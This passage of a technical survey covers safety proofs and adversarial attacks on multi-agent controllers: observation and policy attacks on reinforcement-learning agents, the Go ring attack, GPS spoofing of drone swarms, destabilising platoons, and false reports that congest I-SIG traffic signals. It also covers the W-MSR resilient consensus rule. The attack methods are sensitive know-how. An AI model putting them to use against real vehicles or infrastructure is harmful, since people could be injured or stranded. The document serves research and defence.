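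Loos and colleagues proved the two-car case with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. It works directly with the equations of motion, so the proof also covers the time between decisions. According to the technical report version of *Adaptive Cruise Control*, the most dangerous case is when the leader brakes as hard as possible while the follower accelerates as hard as possible. Users had to supply an intermediate formula for this case, and the prover then finished it with little further help. The remaining cases in that branch of the proof are less dangerous versions of the same situation.

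### From one pair to a whole highway

On a lane with many cars, each controller reads only the position and speed of the car directly ahead and sets only its own car's acceleration. The two-car result therefore applies to any car and the one in front of it, regardless of the rest. This shows that every car stays safely behind the one ahead.

If each car in a lane is safely behind the next, it is also safely behind all the cars further ahead. Suppose car 1 is safely behind car 2, and car 2 is safely behind car 3. Car 1 with weak brakes stops behind the point where car 2 would stop with strong brakes. With weak brakes, car 2 would stop at least as far along the road, but still behind the point where car 3 would stop with strong brakes. Car 1 is therefore safely behind car 3, and the same argument works for a lane of any length. This also means that reaction delays can't build up along a line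 of cars until one crashes.

Lane changes need an extra rule because cars can enter and leave a lane. A car may enter only if it is safely behind the car ahead and the car behind is safely behind it. A car that leaves creates no new danger, because the car behind it was already safely behind the car ahead of it. During a lane change, the car counts as being in both lanes, and the proof for a single lane applies to each.

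Under the rule of Loos and colleagues, a car that wants to merge has to wait until there is room. This avoids a problem with more cooperative schemes, in which merging cars can ask others to make room. If two cars wanted to merge at the same time, one ahead of a third car and one behind it, the third car might be asked to slow down and speed up at once.

The KeYmaera file on the *Adaptive Cruise Control* website covers only the two-car case. The technical report gives the extension to a highway as derivations in the same logic. A later summary of the project, *SPLAT! How to Avoid Bugs while Driving on the Highway*, calls the result the first "mechanized" verification for an arbitrary number of cars. These sources don't make clear whether a computer checked every step of the extension.

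In the proof, the car ahead may brake or accelerate at any time within the physical limits, so even a hostile driver in front can't make the follower hit it. A hostile driver behind can still cause a crash, because the proof assumes that every follower obeys the rule. The proof also doesn't cover attacks on sensors or messages, since it assumes accurate information, and it doesn't show that the cars make progress. Loos and colleagues leave sensor errors, clock synchronisation and curved lanes to future work.

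### What makes a team proof scale

| | Team size | Motion | Main assumptions | What the method establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farooq and Iqbal | 3, 5 or 7 | steps on a grid | sampled neighbours, random starts | estimated risks for the trees over 200 steps |
| Hosseini and colleagues | 2 or 4 | continuous positions | piecewise-linear physics | whether one agent reaches landmarks, over at most nine steps |
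| Kouvaros and colleagues | any | none, only health points | identical agents that can't tell each other apart | whether agents can survive, over at most five steps |
| Loos and colleagues | any | continuous, on straight lanes | accurate information, known brake limits, a safe start | no collisions at any time |

The cruise-control result is by far the strongest, not only because the rule is readable but also because each car has to watch only one other car, and braking is safe whatever that car does. A drone can have neighbours on every side, and backing away from one may bring it closer to another. The argument therefore doesn't apply to swarm rules that add up attraction and repulsion, even though they are about as easy to read.

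A neural controller could also benefit from this proof, because Loos and colleagues point out that the step from two cars to a lane works for any controller proved safe for two cars. It would be enough to show that the network brakes at a rate of at least b, or stays at rest, whenever their condition fails, and that it never exceeds the physical limits. This is a property of a single decision with three inputs, the gap and the two speeds, so a tool that checks only the network could attempt to prove it. The condition's curved boundary would be awkward for tools that work with boxes and straight lines, but they could use a slightly stricter boundary made of straight pieces instead.

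If no such condition on single decisions is known, an engineer can try the one-step proof that the network keeps the system within a set of safe states. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) splits this proof into two parts. A network verifier bounds the network's actions on each piece of the safe set, and a general-purpose solver checks that the physics keeps the state inside the set under those actions. The split check took seconds on networks with two layers of 1,024 neurons, while the undivided check timed out after an hour on every network with more than 56 neurons per layer. Each system in the paper has only one controller, and the engineer still has to supply the safe set. For cars in a lane, the inequality of Loos and colleagues already provides one.

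## Attack experiments on neural multi-agent policies

The proofs about teams assume accurate sensors, or at least that every agent runs the controller in the model. Attack experiments drop these assumptions and measure how much performance a neural controller loses. They test only the attackers someone thought to try, so each result is an upper limit on how well the controller would do against the best possible attacker.

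### Falsified observations

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a formal model of observation attacks, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state. The new model adds a set B(s) of the readings an attacker can show the agent when the true state is s. The agent chooses its action from the false reading, but the next state and the reward still depend on s. In most experiments, B(s) contains the readings in which each sensor value is off by at most ε.

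Suppose the controller π is fixed and always picks the same action for the same reading. If the physics involves no chance, the total reward V(s) that the agent can still collect under the best attack satisfies

V(s) = min over x in B(s) of [ r(s, π(x)) + γV(s′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that the action π(x) leads to from s, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. If chance is involved, the bracket becomes an average. This is the equation for the best policy in an ordinary decision process, with a minimum instead of a maximum and false readings instead of actions. The attacker is therefore also a reinforcement-learning agent, which observes the true state, chooses a false reading as its action, and receives the negative of the victim's reward.

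The attacker needs to plan because the false reading that does the most harm now may not do the most harm over the whole run. Suppose one false reading makes a drone brake and lose 5 points, with no later effect. Another makes it drift slightly and lose 1 point, but leaves it beside a wall, where the next false reading makes it lose 50. With γ = 0.9, the second plan makes the drone lose 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46 points, but an attacker who looks only one step ahead would choose to make it brake. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument for attackers who alter the action itself, for example by adding an error to a motor command.

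Zhang and colleagues attacked networks that control simulated robots, which earn reward mainly by moving forward. The sensor values are normalised, so an ε of 0.05 is small compared with their usual variation.

| Robot | ε | No attack | Random errors | Critic attack | Strongest of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 734 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 914 |
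| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 884 |

Random errors did little harm, but the strongest attack removed about 80% of the reward. The critic attack, which uses an estimate of future reward learned during training, hurt the hopper but had almost no effect on the other two, so Walker2d would have seemed robust if tested with only that attack. Networks that play video games from images can be even more fragile. A network that won every point at Pong lost every point when the attacker could change each pixel by 1/255 of its range.

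### Falsified messages

A message is another input to the controller, so the same model applies if B(s) also includes the false messages an attacker can send. The limit ε suits message codes poorly, so a natural alternative is to limit the number of messages the attacker can change.

When an agent receives few messages and there are few possible codes, a complete check of one decision takes little computation. In Farooq and Iqbal's five-drone team, a drone receives messages from at most four others, each sending one of 128 codes. If one message may be false, there are 4 × 127 = 508 alternatives to try. If all four may be false, there are about 268 million, which is slow but possible for one decision. The possible values of a continuous signal can't all be listed, so checking them requires bounds of the kind that neural network verifiers compute.

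A designer can also build the controller so that a certificate is easy to obtain. For example, a drone might work out a separate recommendation from each of seven messages and follow the majority. If braking wins by five votes to two, one false message can only reduce this to four against three, so the drone still brakes. In general, k false messages can't change the decision if the winning action leads by more than 2k votes. However, no single recommendation can combine information from several neighbours, which is often the reason for communicating. The guarantee also fails if the attacker controls more than k messages.

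### Hostile agents

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) trained hostile agents in two-player games between simulated robots, in which each robot observes the position of the other's joints. The victim's network was held fixed and only its opponent was trained. This makes the victim part of the opponent's environment, so training the opponent is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. A fixed victim is realistic for safety-critical systems because engineers usually freeze a controller after validating it.

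In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. A normally trained blocker won 47% of the time, while an adversarial one won 86%. The adversarial blocker fell to the ground and stayed there, lying in contorted positions that made the runner lose its balance. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the runner.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner failed because of what it saw. They replaced its view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position and left everything else unchanged. This "masked" runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, so physical contact hadn't caused the earlier failures. But masking is a poor defence, because the normal blocker beat the masked runner in 78% of games. Similarly, a drone that ignored its neighbours would be safe from this kind of manipulation but would collide with them.

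Unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the result either. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of these games. They won 30% to 50% of penalty shootouts, however, so an attack in that game has to win more often than that to be meaningful evidence. The attack also didn't work on every victim. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the adversary, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than normal opponents did.

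Later attackers have more specific goals than winning. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, use one language model to propose reward functions for the attacker and another to pick the one that works best in training. In the sumo game, for example, the attacker can earn a bonus for destabilising its opponent. Extra training then focuses on states where a bad action by the victim does the most damage. Jiang and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier adversarial policies achieved. Their attacker doesn't know the victim's network, but it sees the victim's observations, which may be hard to obtain outside a simulation.

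### The Go attacks and three defences

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports an attack on KataGo, a superhuman Go program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The attack works even when KataGo searches up to ten million positions per move. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group. One of the researchers learned the technique and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

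Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. KataGo's developers had created the first by starting a small share of its training games (0.08% at first) from positions that arise in the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced the network's architecture with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the blind spot.

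The first defence cut the original attacker's win rate to 0%, but further training of that attacker raised it to 92% and took only 8% as much computation as the defence. The table shows other results. A "visit" is one step of KataGo's search, and KataGo is superhuman with about 64 or more visits per move.

| Victim | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
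| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | last attacker of the series, trained for longer | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The gift attack uses a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks, so the old architecture did not cause that vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues think that self-play, in which a program learns only from games against itself, is a likely remaining explanation.

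The defences gave some protection. One attacker won 97% of games against the old network at 4,096 visits, and no attacker did as well against the defended networks at high visits. Each defended program also beat nearly all the attackers it had trained against. However, it learned to recognise those attacks rather than rings in general, even though amateurs can easily learn the general rule. Gleave and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the runner. Retraining protected it against one adversary, but a second round of the attack found another, which physically tripped the runner instead of confusing it.

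In a safety case, a test against known attackers is therefore weak evidence about new ones, including those that use a slight variation of the same idea. Go is easier to defend than a road or an airspace in some respects, because the attacker can make only legal moves and the victim can spend longer computing its own. On the other hand, a Go program defeated by a rare strategy loses only one game, and its developers never designed the original network to resist attack.

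### From opponents to teammates

An attacker faces the same kind of problem in a cooperative team. If one drone in a team of five is hostile and the other four have fixed controllers, those four are part of the hostile drone's environment. If the attacker instead falsifies one drone's sensors, all five controllers are part of the environment, and the attacker's actions are the false readings. A reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for the best attack in both cases.

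The size of the damage is harder to predict from the experiments above, because they use single robots or two opponents. An attacked drone can fail at its own part of the task, and its movements and messages can also mislead the other drones. Cooperation also makes it harder to say what counts as a weakness. Gleave and colleagues chose games where one side's gain is the other's loss because, in a cooperative task such as driving, even the best possible policy may be exploitable. A driver who relies on others to stay in their lane is vulnerable to someone who doesn't, but driving would be impossible without some of that reliance.

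A control for the loss of a team member can change how an attack result is interpreted. Suppose, as an invented example, that a team of drones reaches its targets in 80% of runs, in 55% when one drone moves at random, and in 50% when that drone is trained to do harm. The attack appears to lower the success rate by 30 percentage points, but 25 of those come from having one fewer useful drone. Spare drones are the remedy for those 25 points, and hardening the networks is the remedy for only the other five.

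### Hardening and its cost

The simplest form of hardening is adversarial training, in which the agent trains while under attack. It is a standard defence for image classifiers, but Zhang and colleagues found that a straightforward version badly degraded their robots' performance. The hopper's reward without any attack fell from 3,168 to 174 when the attacker was active for half of the training steps, and to 6 when the attacker was always active.

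They had more success with a smoothness penalty. For each state visited in training, the algorithm estimates how much a false reading within the limit could change the agent's action, and subtracts a multiple of this from the objective. A theorem motivates the penalty. If D is the largest change that any allowed false reading can cause in the probabilities of the actions, in any state, then the attack costs at most

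αD, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (the largest reward in one step)

This bound is too loose to serve as a certificate. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, while the agent can't earn more than 100 in total. The bound is then informative only if D is below about 0.5%. A deterministic controller has D = 1 as soon as one false reading changes its action in any state, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a typical decision tree either. Still, the penalty worked well in practice. The humanoid's reward rose from 5,271 to 6,624 without an attack, and from 884 to 6,074 under the strongest of the five attacks. The hopper's reward under attack improved less, to 1,403.

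More recently, *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reward policies lose when trained against the strongest attacker. It compared this training with ordinary training and with BAR-PPO, a gentler method the paper introduces. Each cell gives the reward without an attack, followed by the lowest reward under six attacks.

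| Robot | Ordinary training | Strongest attacker | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant (four legs) | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest attacker reduced ordinary performance by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues argue that this loss comes from how training searches for a policy rather than from an unavoidable trade-off. Training improves a policy in small steps and stops when no small step helps. Most policies perform badly against a very strong attacker, including those on the way to a good one, so training tends to stop at a policy that is robust but slow. BAR-PPO instead trains against an attacker that changes the agent's action as much as possible, whether or not the change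 does harm. It also mixes in ordinary training. It reduced ordinary performance by 4% on HalfCheetah and 7% on Ant, and not at all on the other two tasks. However, the attacks still removed between 34% and 64% of its reward.

The claim that robustness need not reduce performance also holds only when no allowed false reading can change which action is best. This condition often fails near a safety limit. If a car should brake at 30 metres but keep its speed at 34 metres, and its distance sensor may be wrong by 5 metres, training cannot make it act correctly in both cases. It has to brake early and lose some speed to stay safe.

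One kind of certificate uses the linear bounds from network verifiers to show that the chosen action keeps the highest score for every reading in B(s). A network can do well under attack without such a certificate. One of Zhang and colleagues' hardened Pong networks won every point under attack, but the bounds certified none of its decisions.

The other kind, randomised smoothing, runs the controller on many noisy copies of the reading and takes the most common action. Suppose a car must either brake or keep its speed, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the controller brakes on 90% of the copies. A standard result then guarantees that shifting the reading by up to 1.28 metres can't change the most common action. The network has to run many times per decision. It must also perform well on noisy inputs, so a larger guarantee usually means lower accuracy. As with trees, either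 kind of certificate covers only a single decision.

Schott and colleagues describe another defence, defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's action probabilities to smooth its decision boundaries. Strong attacks still defeat it, including some that use no gradients. Distilling a network into a tree is a different procedure, but this failure is a reason not to assume that imitation alone removes a weakness.

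### Why a few attacks overstate robustness

Learned attackers have settings, such as the learning rate, and a badly tuned attacker makes its victim look robust. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained agents with six hardening methods and attacked each agent with the same 432 configurations of one learned attack. The most damaging 5% of configurations, about 22 per agent, overlapped little between agents. Settings that work well against one agent therefore often fail against another, so a researcher who tunes an attack on an old hardening method and reuses it on a new one will probably overestimate the new method's robustness.

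Andam and colleagues used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, while most earlier work used 30 to 200. The attackers belonged to three families. The first learns to estimate the victim's future reward and uses the estimate to choose false readings. The second learns the false readings directly, as in the equation for V(s). The third learns to choose a target action for the victim, then uses the network's gradient to find a reading that pushes the victim towards that action. Testing all six methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per task.

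The paper's own method, Advis, had the highest worst-case reward on all three main tasks. It computes bounds on the network's outputs, uses them to estimate how likely each recorded action would be under attack, and reweights the training runs accordingly. On Walker2d its worst result was 2,155, compared with 1,624 for the next best method, but its reward without an attack was 4,627, while the best of the other methods reached 6,403. The main comparison includes no agent with ordinary training, so it doesn't show how much hardening itself lowered the reward without an attack.

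An agent's average result can hide rare catastrophic failures. In one comparison of five agents, the one with the best average failed catastrophically against a few attackers, while another never did. Andam and colleagues therefore also report the average over the worst few per cent of attackers. On Walker2d, Advis beats the smoothness penalty over the worst 1% or 2% of attackers but loses to it over the worst 10%. For a safety-critical system, the average over the worst 1% or 2% seems the better guide, since an attacker can try many settings in simulation and use only the most effective.

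Results from different studies can also be hard to reconcile. WocaR, a method that trains a second network to estimate worst-case reward, kept a reward of 2,270 on HalfCheetah in the tests of Li and colleagues but fell to −89 in those of Andam and colleagues, with the same ε. On the same task, the smoothness penalty did better in the tests of Andam and colleagues, with 3,796 instead of 1,443, so their larger number of attackers alone does not explain the differences. Andam and colleagues also rewrote the training software, used a newer simulator and tested each method without the extra penalties that earlier versions included. They found that an error in the original code for the smoothness penalty had spread to later projects. They chose each method's training settings by its results against the same attackers used for the final scores, which probably makes all six methods look somewhat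 better than they would against new attackers.

These experiments show that neural controllers are fragile, but not that trees or formulas are any less so, because none of them tests a transparent controller under the same attack. The attacker's equation does not require π to be a network, and a hostile agent can learn to exploit a decision tree by playing against it. A tree may even be easier to attack with falsified readings, because the leaves whose boxes overlap B(s) give the exact list of actions that the attacker can cause, whereas a gradient search on a network may miss some. A defender could use the same list to compute the worst case for a small system instead of estimating it from thousands of attackers.

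## Attack experiments on hand-written coordination rules

Researchers have attacked published coordination rules for drone swarms, vehicle platoons and traffic signals, nearly always in simulation, and in each case a single false or hostile participant did serious harm. This suggests that being readable does not make a rule hard to attack. However, another equally simple rule has been proven to resist every attacker of a stated kind.

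### Drone swarms

The GPS attack from the first section falsifies one drone's position and makes a different drone crash. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, in *SwarmFuzz* (2023), call the weakness it exploits a swarm propagation vulnerability.

In 2026, researchers tested two published rules in a simulator. The Vicsek rule, from 2018, keeps drones in formation by matching their velocities, and its designers flew it on 30 real drones. The Olfati-Saber rule, from 2002, steers each drone by attraction and repulsion. Both rules depend entirely on GPS to avoid collisions.

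In an invented example of the attack on a Vicsek-type rule, a drone is about to pass an obstacle on its left. Obstacle avoidance pushes it to the right at 1.5 metres per second, while the formation term pulls it to the left at 0.2 metres per second for every metre that a neighbour on that side is too far away. If the neighbour is 3 metres too far away, the pull is 0.6 metres per second, so the drone moves right at 0.9 metres per second. If a false GPS signal then makes the neighbour report a position 5 metres further left, the pull rises to 1.6 metres per second and outweighs obstacle avoidance. The drone drifts towards the obstacle at 0.1 metres per second, even though it has calculated the sum correctly.

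The Vicsek swarms had to reach a destination about 230 metres away, with one obstacle halfway. The Olfati-Saber swarms explored an area of 300 by 300 metres with 14 obstacles. Without an attack, no drone collided with anything. Yao and colleagues ran 100 missions for each combination of rule, swarm size and GPS error. Each attack gave one drone a false position, and they counted it as successful if it made another drone crash or stop making progress. The table gives the share of missions in which each of their two search tools found a successful attack.

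| Drones | GPS error | Vicsek, first tool | Vicsek, second tool | Olfati-Saber, second tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 m | 21% | 28% | 61% |
| 10 | 5 m | 36% | 42% | 87% |
| 15 | 5 m | 54% | 83% | 97% |
| 5 | 10 m | 49% | 49% | 75% |
| 10 | 10 m | 59% | 65% | 99% |
| 15 | 10 m | 74% | 94% | 100% |
| Average | | 48.8% | 60.2% | 86.5% |

The first tool found no successful attack on the Olfati-Saber rule, but the second broke it in most missions. An engineer who used only the first tool would have concluded that this rule was the safer of the two. The first tool estimates which drones influence which others, and its estimate did not fit the Olfati-Saber swarm. Its numerical search could also overshoot the right answer. The result depended heavily on the search method for the Vicsek rule too. With five drones and a 10-metre error, random search succeeded in 8% of missions and the first tool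 in 49%.

The second tool compares a run without an attack to one with the strongest attack allowed. If a drone passes an obstacle on one side in the first run and on the other side in the second, an attack of intermediate strength should send it into the obstacle, provided its path changes gradually with attack strength. If the drone passes on the same side in both runs, the tool stops testing that case. Yao and colleagues observed that weaker attacks also fail in such cases, but they did not prove it, and the tool tries only a narrow set of false positions. Missions in which it found no successful attack may therefore still be vulnerable.

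The table is not a fair comparison of the two rules, because the Olfati-Saber swarms had more obstacles to hit and their drones could also hit each other, whereas the attacks on the Vicsek rule caused only collisions with the obstacle. The effect of swarm size is also uncertain, because the larger swarms started in the same 50-metre range as the smaller ones and so were more crowded. *May the Swarm Be With You* (2022), a poster with early results on this kind of attack, reports success rates of 77% and 93% for errors of 5 and 10 metres, compared with the first tool's averages of 37% and 61%. The rates probably depend a lot on which missions the researchers choose.

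Because the rules are readable, an engineer can trace a crash to a particular term, but repairing the rule is harder. The obvious repair for the Vicsek rule is to give obstacle avoidance priority over formation. The Olfati-Saber rule already does this, and it fails in other ways. In one case, a drone with others around it stopped in front of an obstacle, and another drone flew into the stopped drone. In another, a drone swerved to avoid an obstacle and crossed another drone's path.

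Being able to read the rules also did not help the attacker much. The second tool only simulates the swarm and records where the drones go, so it would work in much the same way on a neural controller. Nobody has reported comparing the two kinds of controller with this tool, so these success rates don't show whether a neural swarm would do better or worse. Yao and colleagues recommend checking GPS against other sensors and allowing for sensor errors when tuning the rule's weights. Both suggestions apply to either kind of controller.

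### Vehicle platoons

Platoons are vulnerable to hostile members. Dadras (2019), in *Security of Vehicular Platooning*, studied a simple rule in which each vehicle reacts to the vehicle ahead and the one behind:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap ahead − gap behind) + k₂ × (speed ahead + speed behind − 2 × own speed)

The first term moves the vehicle towards the middle of the space between its neighbours. The second slows the vehicle when it is faster than its neighbours and speeds it up when it is slower. If every vehicle follows the rule with suitable constants, spacing errors shrink towards zero.

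A hostile member can change the constants in its own vehicle so that it amplifies oscillations instead of damping them. If z lists all the errors in spacing and speed, the platoon follows the equation

dz/dt = Az

where A is a matrix of constants. The errors die out if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. The attacker controls only a few entries of A, but changing them can give one eigenvalue a positive real part, and then the errors grow. *Vehicular Platooning in an Adversarial Environment* (2015), which first presented this analysis, claims a proof that the attack works from any position in the platoon.

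The proof in the dissertation has a gap. It shows that xᵀAx is positive for some vector x and concludes that A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. This inference is valid for symmetric matrices, but A is not symmetric. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1) gives xᵀAx = 8 for x = (1, 1), although both its eigenvalues are −1. The result is probably still correct, because Dadras also calculated the point at which platoons of 3 to 10 vehicles, though not longer ones, become unstable, and the attack was feasible from every follower's position.

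An attacker could also cause a crash by accelerating into the vehicle ahead. Exploiting the instability makes the crash worse, because the other vehicles swing back and forth at ever higher speeds before they hit the leader. Dadras found that the average relative speed at impact could be 60% higher than with simple acceleration, and the kinetic energy 160% higher. The two figures are consistent, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, and 1.6 times the speed gives about 2.6 times the energy.

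Besides stability, platoon designers usually check string stability, which means that errors shrink as they pass from one vehicle to the next. When the vehicles are identical and honest, string stability guarantees stability. Dadras found examples in which a platoon under attack keeps one property and loses the other, so a designer who monitors only one could miss the attack.

The model simplifies a real platoon to identical vehicles on a straight, dedicated lane, with no limit on acceleration and no emergency braking. Unlike the cruise-control rule that Loos and colleagues proved safe, this rule does not force a vehicle to brake when the gap becomes too short. Adding such an override seems a promising defence. Al-Hashimi, Oza and colleagues tested a countermeasure for platoons on a hardware testbed and report that it let the vehicles slow down gradually without colliding.

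The rule's simplicity helped the attacker here. Its equations are linear, so an attacker who knows them can calculate in advance which changes will destabilise the platoon, with the same mathematics the designer used to make it stable. Against a neural controller, the attacker would probably have to search by simulation.

### Traffic signals

The US Department of Transportation sponsored I-SIG, a traffic signal controller that receives the position and speed of approaching cars by radio and plans the light timings to minimise their total delay. In tests at real intersections in Arizona and California, it reduced delay by 26.6%. Its planner is an optimisation algorithm that engineers wrote by hand, and its code is public.

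Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, simulated one car that sends false positions and speeds. The car has valid credentials, so checking digital signatures does not stop it. They took 873 snapshots of simulated traffic, tried every false report available to the car in each one, and kept the most harmful. Delay increased in 99.9% of the snapshots, by 68.1% on average. The system would then be worse than having no I-SIG at all:

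0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234

This means 23.4% more delay than without the system. The figure is a rough estimate because it combines a reduction measured on real roads with an increase that the planner's own model estimated from simulated traffic.

A single car that reports a very late arrival can delay many others, even though the planner typically handles more than 100 cars. The planner first finds the plans that leave the fewest cars unserved, and only then picks the one with the least total delay. By default it plans two stages ahead, which gives each direction only one green light in the plan, so it keeps the light green for the late car. If this makes 40 other cars wait an extra 20 seconds each, it adds 800 seconds of delay. A planner that only minimised delay would leave the late car for the next green light.

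Chen and colleagues call this the "last vehicle advantage". It arises because the developers limited the number of stages so that the roadside computer could meet its deadline of about five to seven seconds for each plan. With more stages, fewer snapshots were vulnerable to this attack.

I-SIG has another weakness that more computing power would not remove. Until about 95% of cars have the necessary radio, it has to estimate where the other cars are, and one false report of a stationary car can make it infer a whole queue. Chen and colleagues simulated attacks on a model of a real intersection, using an hour of traffic they had filmed and counted. Cars waiting to turn left filled their lanes and blocked the traffic going straight. During the jam, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute.

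The attack causes congestion rather than collisions. The signal hardware enforces minimum and maximum green times regardless of the planner's output. Chen and colleagues suggest defending against the attack with more robust algorithms for the transition period, faster roadside computers, and sensors under the road operator's control that can detect false reports.

### A rule that limits the attacker's influence

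In these three systems, a single participant can have far more influence than its share of the group. One simple rule prevents this for the task of agreeing on a number, such as a common speed or heading. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013), analysed this rule, which they call W-MSR (for "weighted mean subsequence reduced"). The designer chooses a number F, the largest number of attackers the group should withstand. At each step, every honest agent does the following:

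1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Among the values greater than its own, it discards the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. Among the values smaller than its own, it discards the F smallest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and those that remain.

Suppose five agents all receive each other's values. Four are honest and have the values 10, 11, 12 and 13, while an attacker sends 100. With plain averaging, every honest agent moves to 146/5 = 29.2. If the attacker keeps sending 100, they move to 43.4 at the next step and continue towards 100.

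With W-MSR, F = 1 and equal weights, the agent at 11 discards 100 and 10, and moves to the average of 11, 12 and 13, which is 12. This is what happens to all four:

| Current value | Discards | Averages | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10, 11, 12, 13 | 11.5 |
| 11 | 10 and 100 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |
| 12 | 10 and 100 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |
| 13 | 10 and 100 | 11, 12, 13 | 12 |

Three agents agree after one step, and the fourth gets closer to 12 with every further step. None of them has to work out who the attacker is. But they also discard honest information, in this case the value 10.

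The attacker still has some influence. If it always sends 10 instead of 100, the honest agents settle at about 10.9 instead of 12. But it can never push an honest agent outside the range of the honest values. If an honest agent kept a value higher than every honest value, that value would have to come from an attacker. Since the value is above the agent's own, the agent would also have discarded F others at least as high. Those would have to come from attackers too, making F + 1 attackers, one more than the rule allows for. The same argument works for low values.

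This is a certificate for the whole run, and it holds even if the attackers cooperate and know everything about the network and the other agents. Unlike the results for the Go programs and the drone swarms, it can't be overturned by a better attack of this kind.

In *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022) checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. They wrote a full proof of the argument about the range, which the original paper only outlined, filled gaps elsewhere, and corrected an imprecise statement of the main theorem. The theorem held, but their corrections show that the proof of even a short, readable rule can be easy to get slightly wrong.

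### The condition on the network

Staying within the honest range doesn't guarantee that the agents agree. Suppose six honest agents form two groups of three, with the first group starting at 10 and the second at 20. Each agent receives values from the other two in its group and from one agent in the other group. With F = 1, every agent in the first group discards the single 20 it receives as the largest value, and every agent in the second group discards the single 10 as the smallest. No agent ever changes its value, even though there is no attacker.

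This network would split into separate parts only if at least three agents failed, so it is well connected by the usual measure. LeBlanc and colleagues note that other algorithms can reach agreement despite F attackers if this number is at least 2F + 1, as it is here. But those algorithms need to know more about the network than an agent can learn from its neighbours' values.

W-MSR instead requires a property called (r, s)-robustness. Take any two groups of agents that have no member in common. At least one of these statements must be true:

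- Every agent in the first group has at least r neighbours outside that group.
- Every agent in the second group has at least r neighbours outside that group.
- The two groups together contain at least s agents that have at least r neighbours outside their own group.

By the main theorem, the honest agents always reach agreement if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. For F = 1, the condition is (2, 2)-robustness. The network with two groups of three is not (2, 2)-robust because each agent has only one neighbour outside its group. The network of five fully connected agents is (2, 2)-robust because the smaller of any two non-overlapping groups has at most two members, and each member has at least three neighbours outside the group.

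A platoon in which each vehicle observes only the ones directly ahead and behind fails the condition. If we split the line in the middle, only the two vehicles at the split have a neighbour in the other half, and each has just one. W-MSR therefore can't protect the platoon unless the vehicles also exchange values with others further away.

### What the theorem leaves out

The guarantee holds only if there are at most F attackers. If F = 1 and two attackers send the value 100 to honest agents at 10, 11 and 12, the agent at 11 discards only one of the false values and moves to 41. A drone with a falsified sensor counts as an attacker even if it follows the rule, because the value it sends is wrong.

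The version of the theorem that Tekriwal and colleagues checked also assumes that the network never changes, that all agents update at the same time, and that an attacker sends the same value to all its neighbours. The last assumption suits radio broadcasts but not private messages. LeBlanc and colleagues give further conditions for changing networks and for attackers who send different values to different neighbours. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Asynchronous Robust Networks* (LeBlanc and Koutsoukos, 2012) covers agents that do not update at the same time. The theorem shows that the agents eventually get arbitrarily close to agreement, but not how long this takes.

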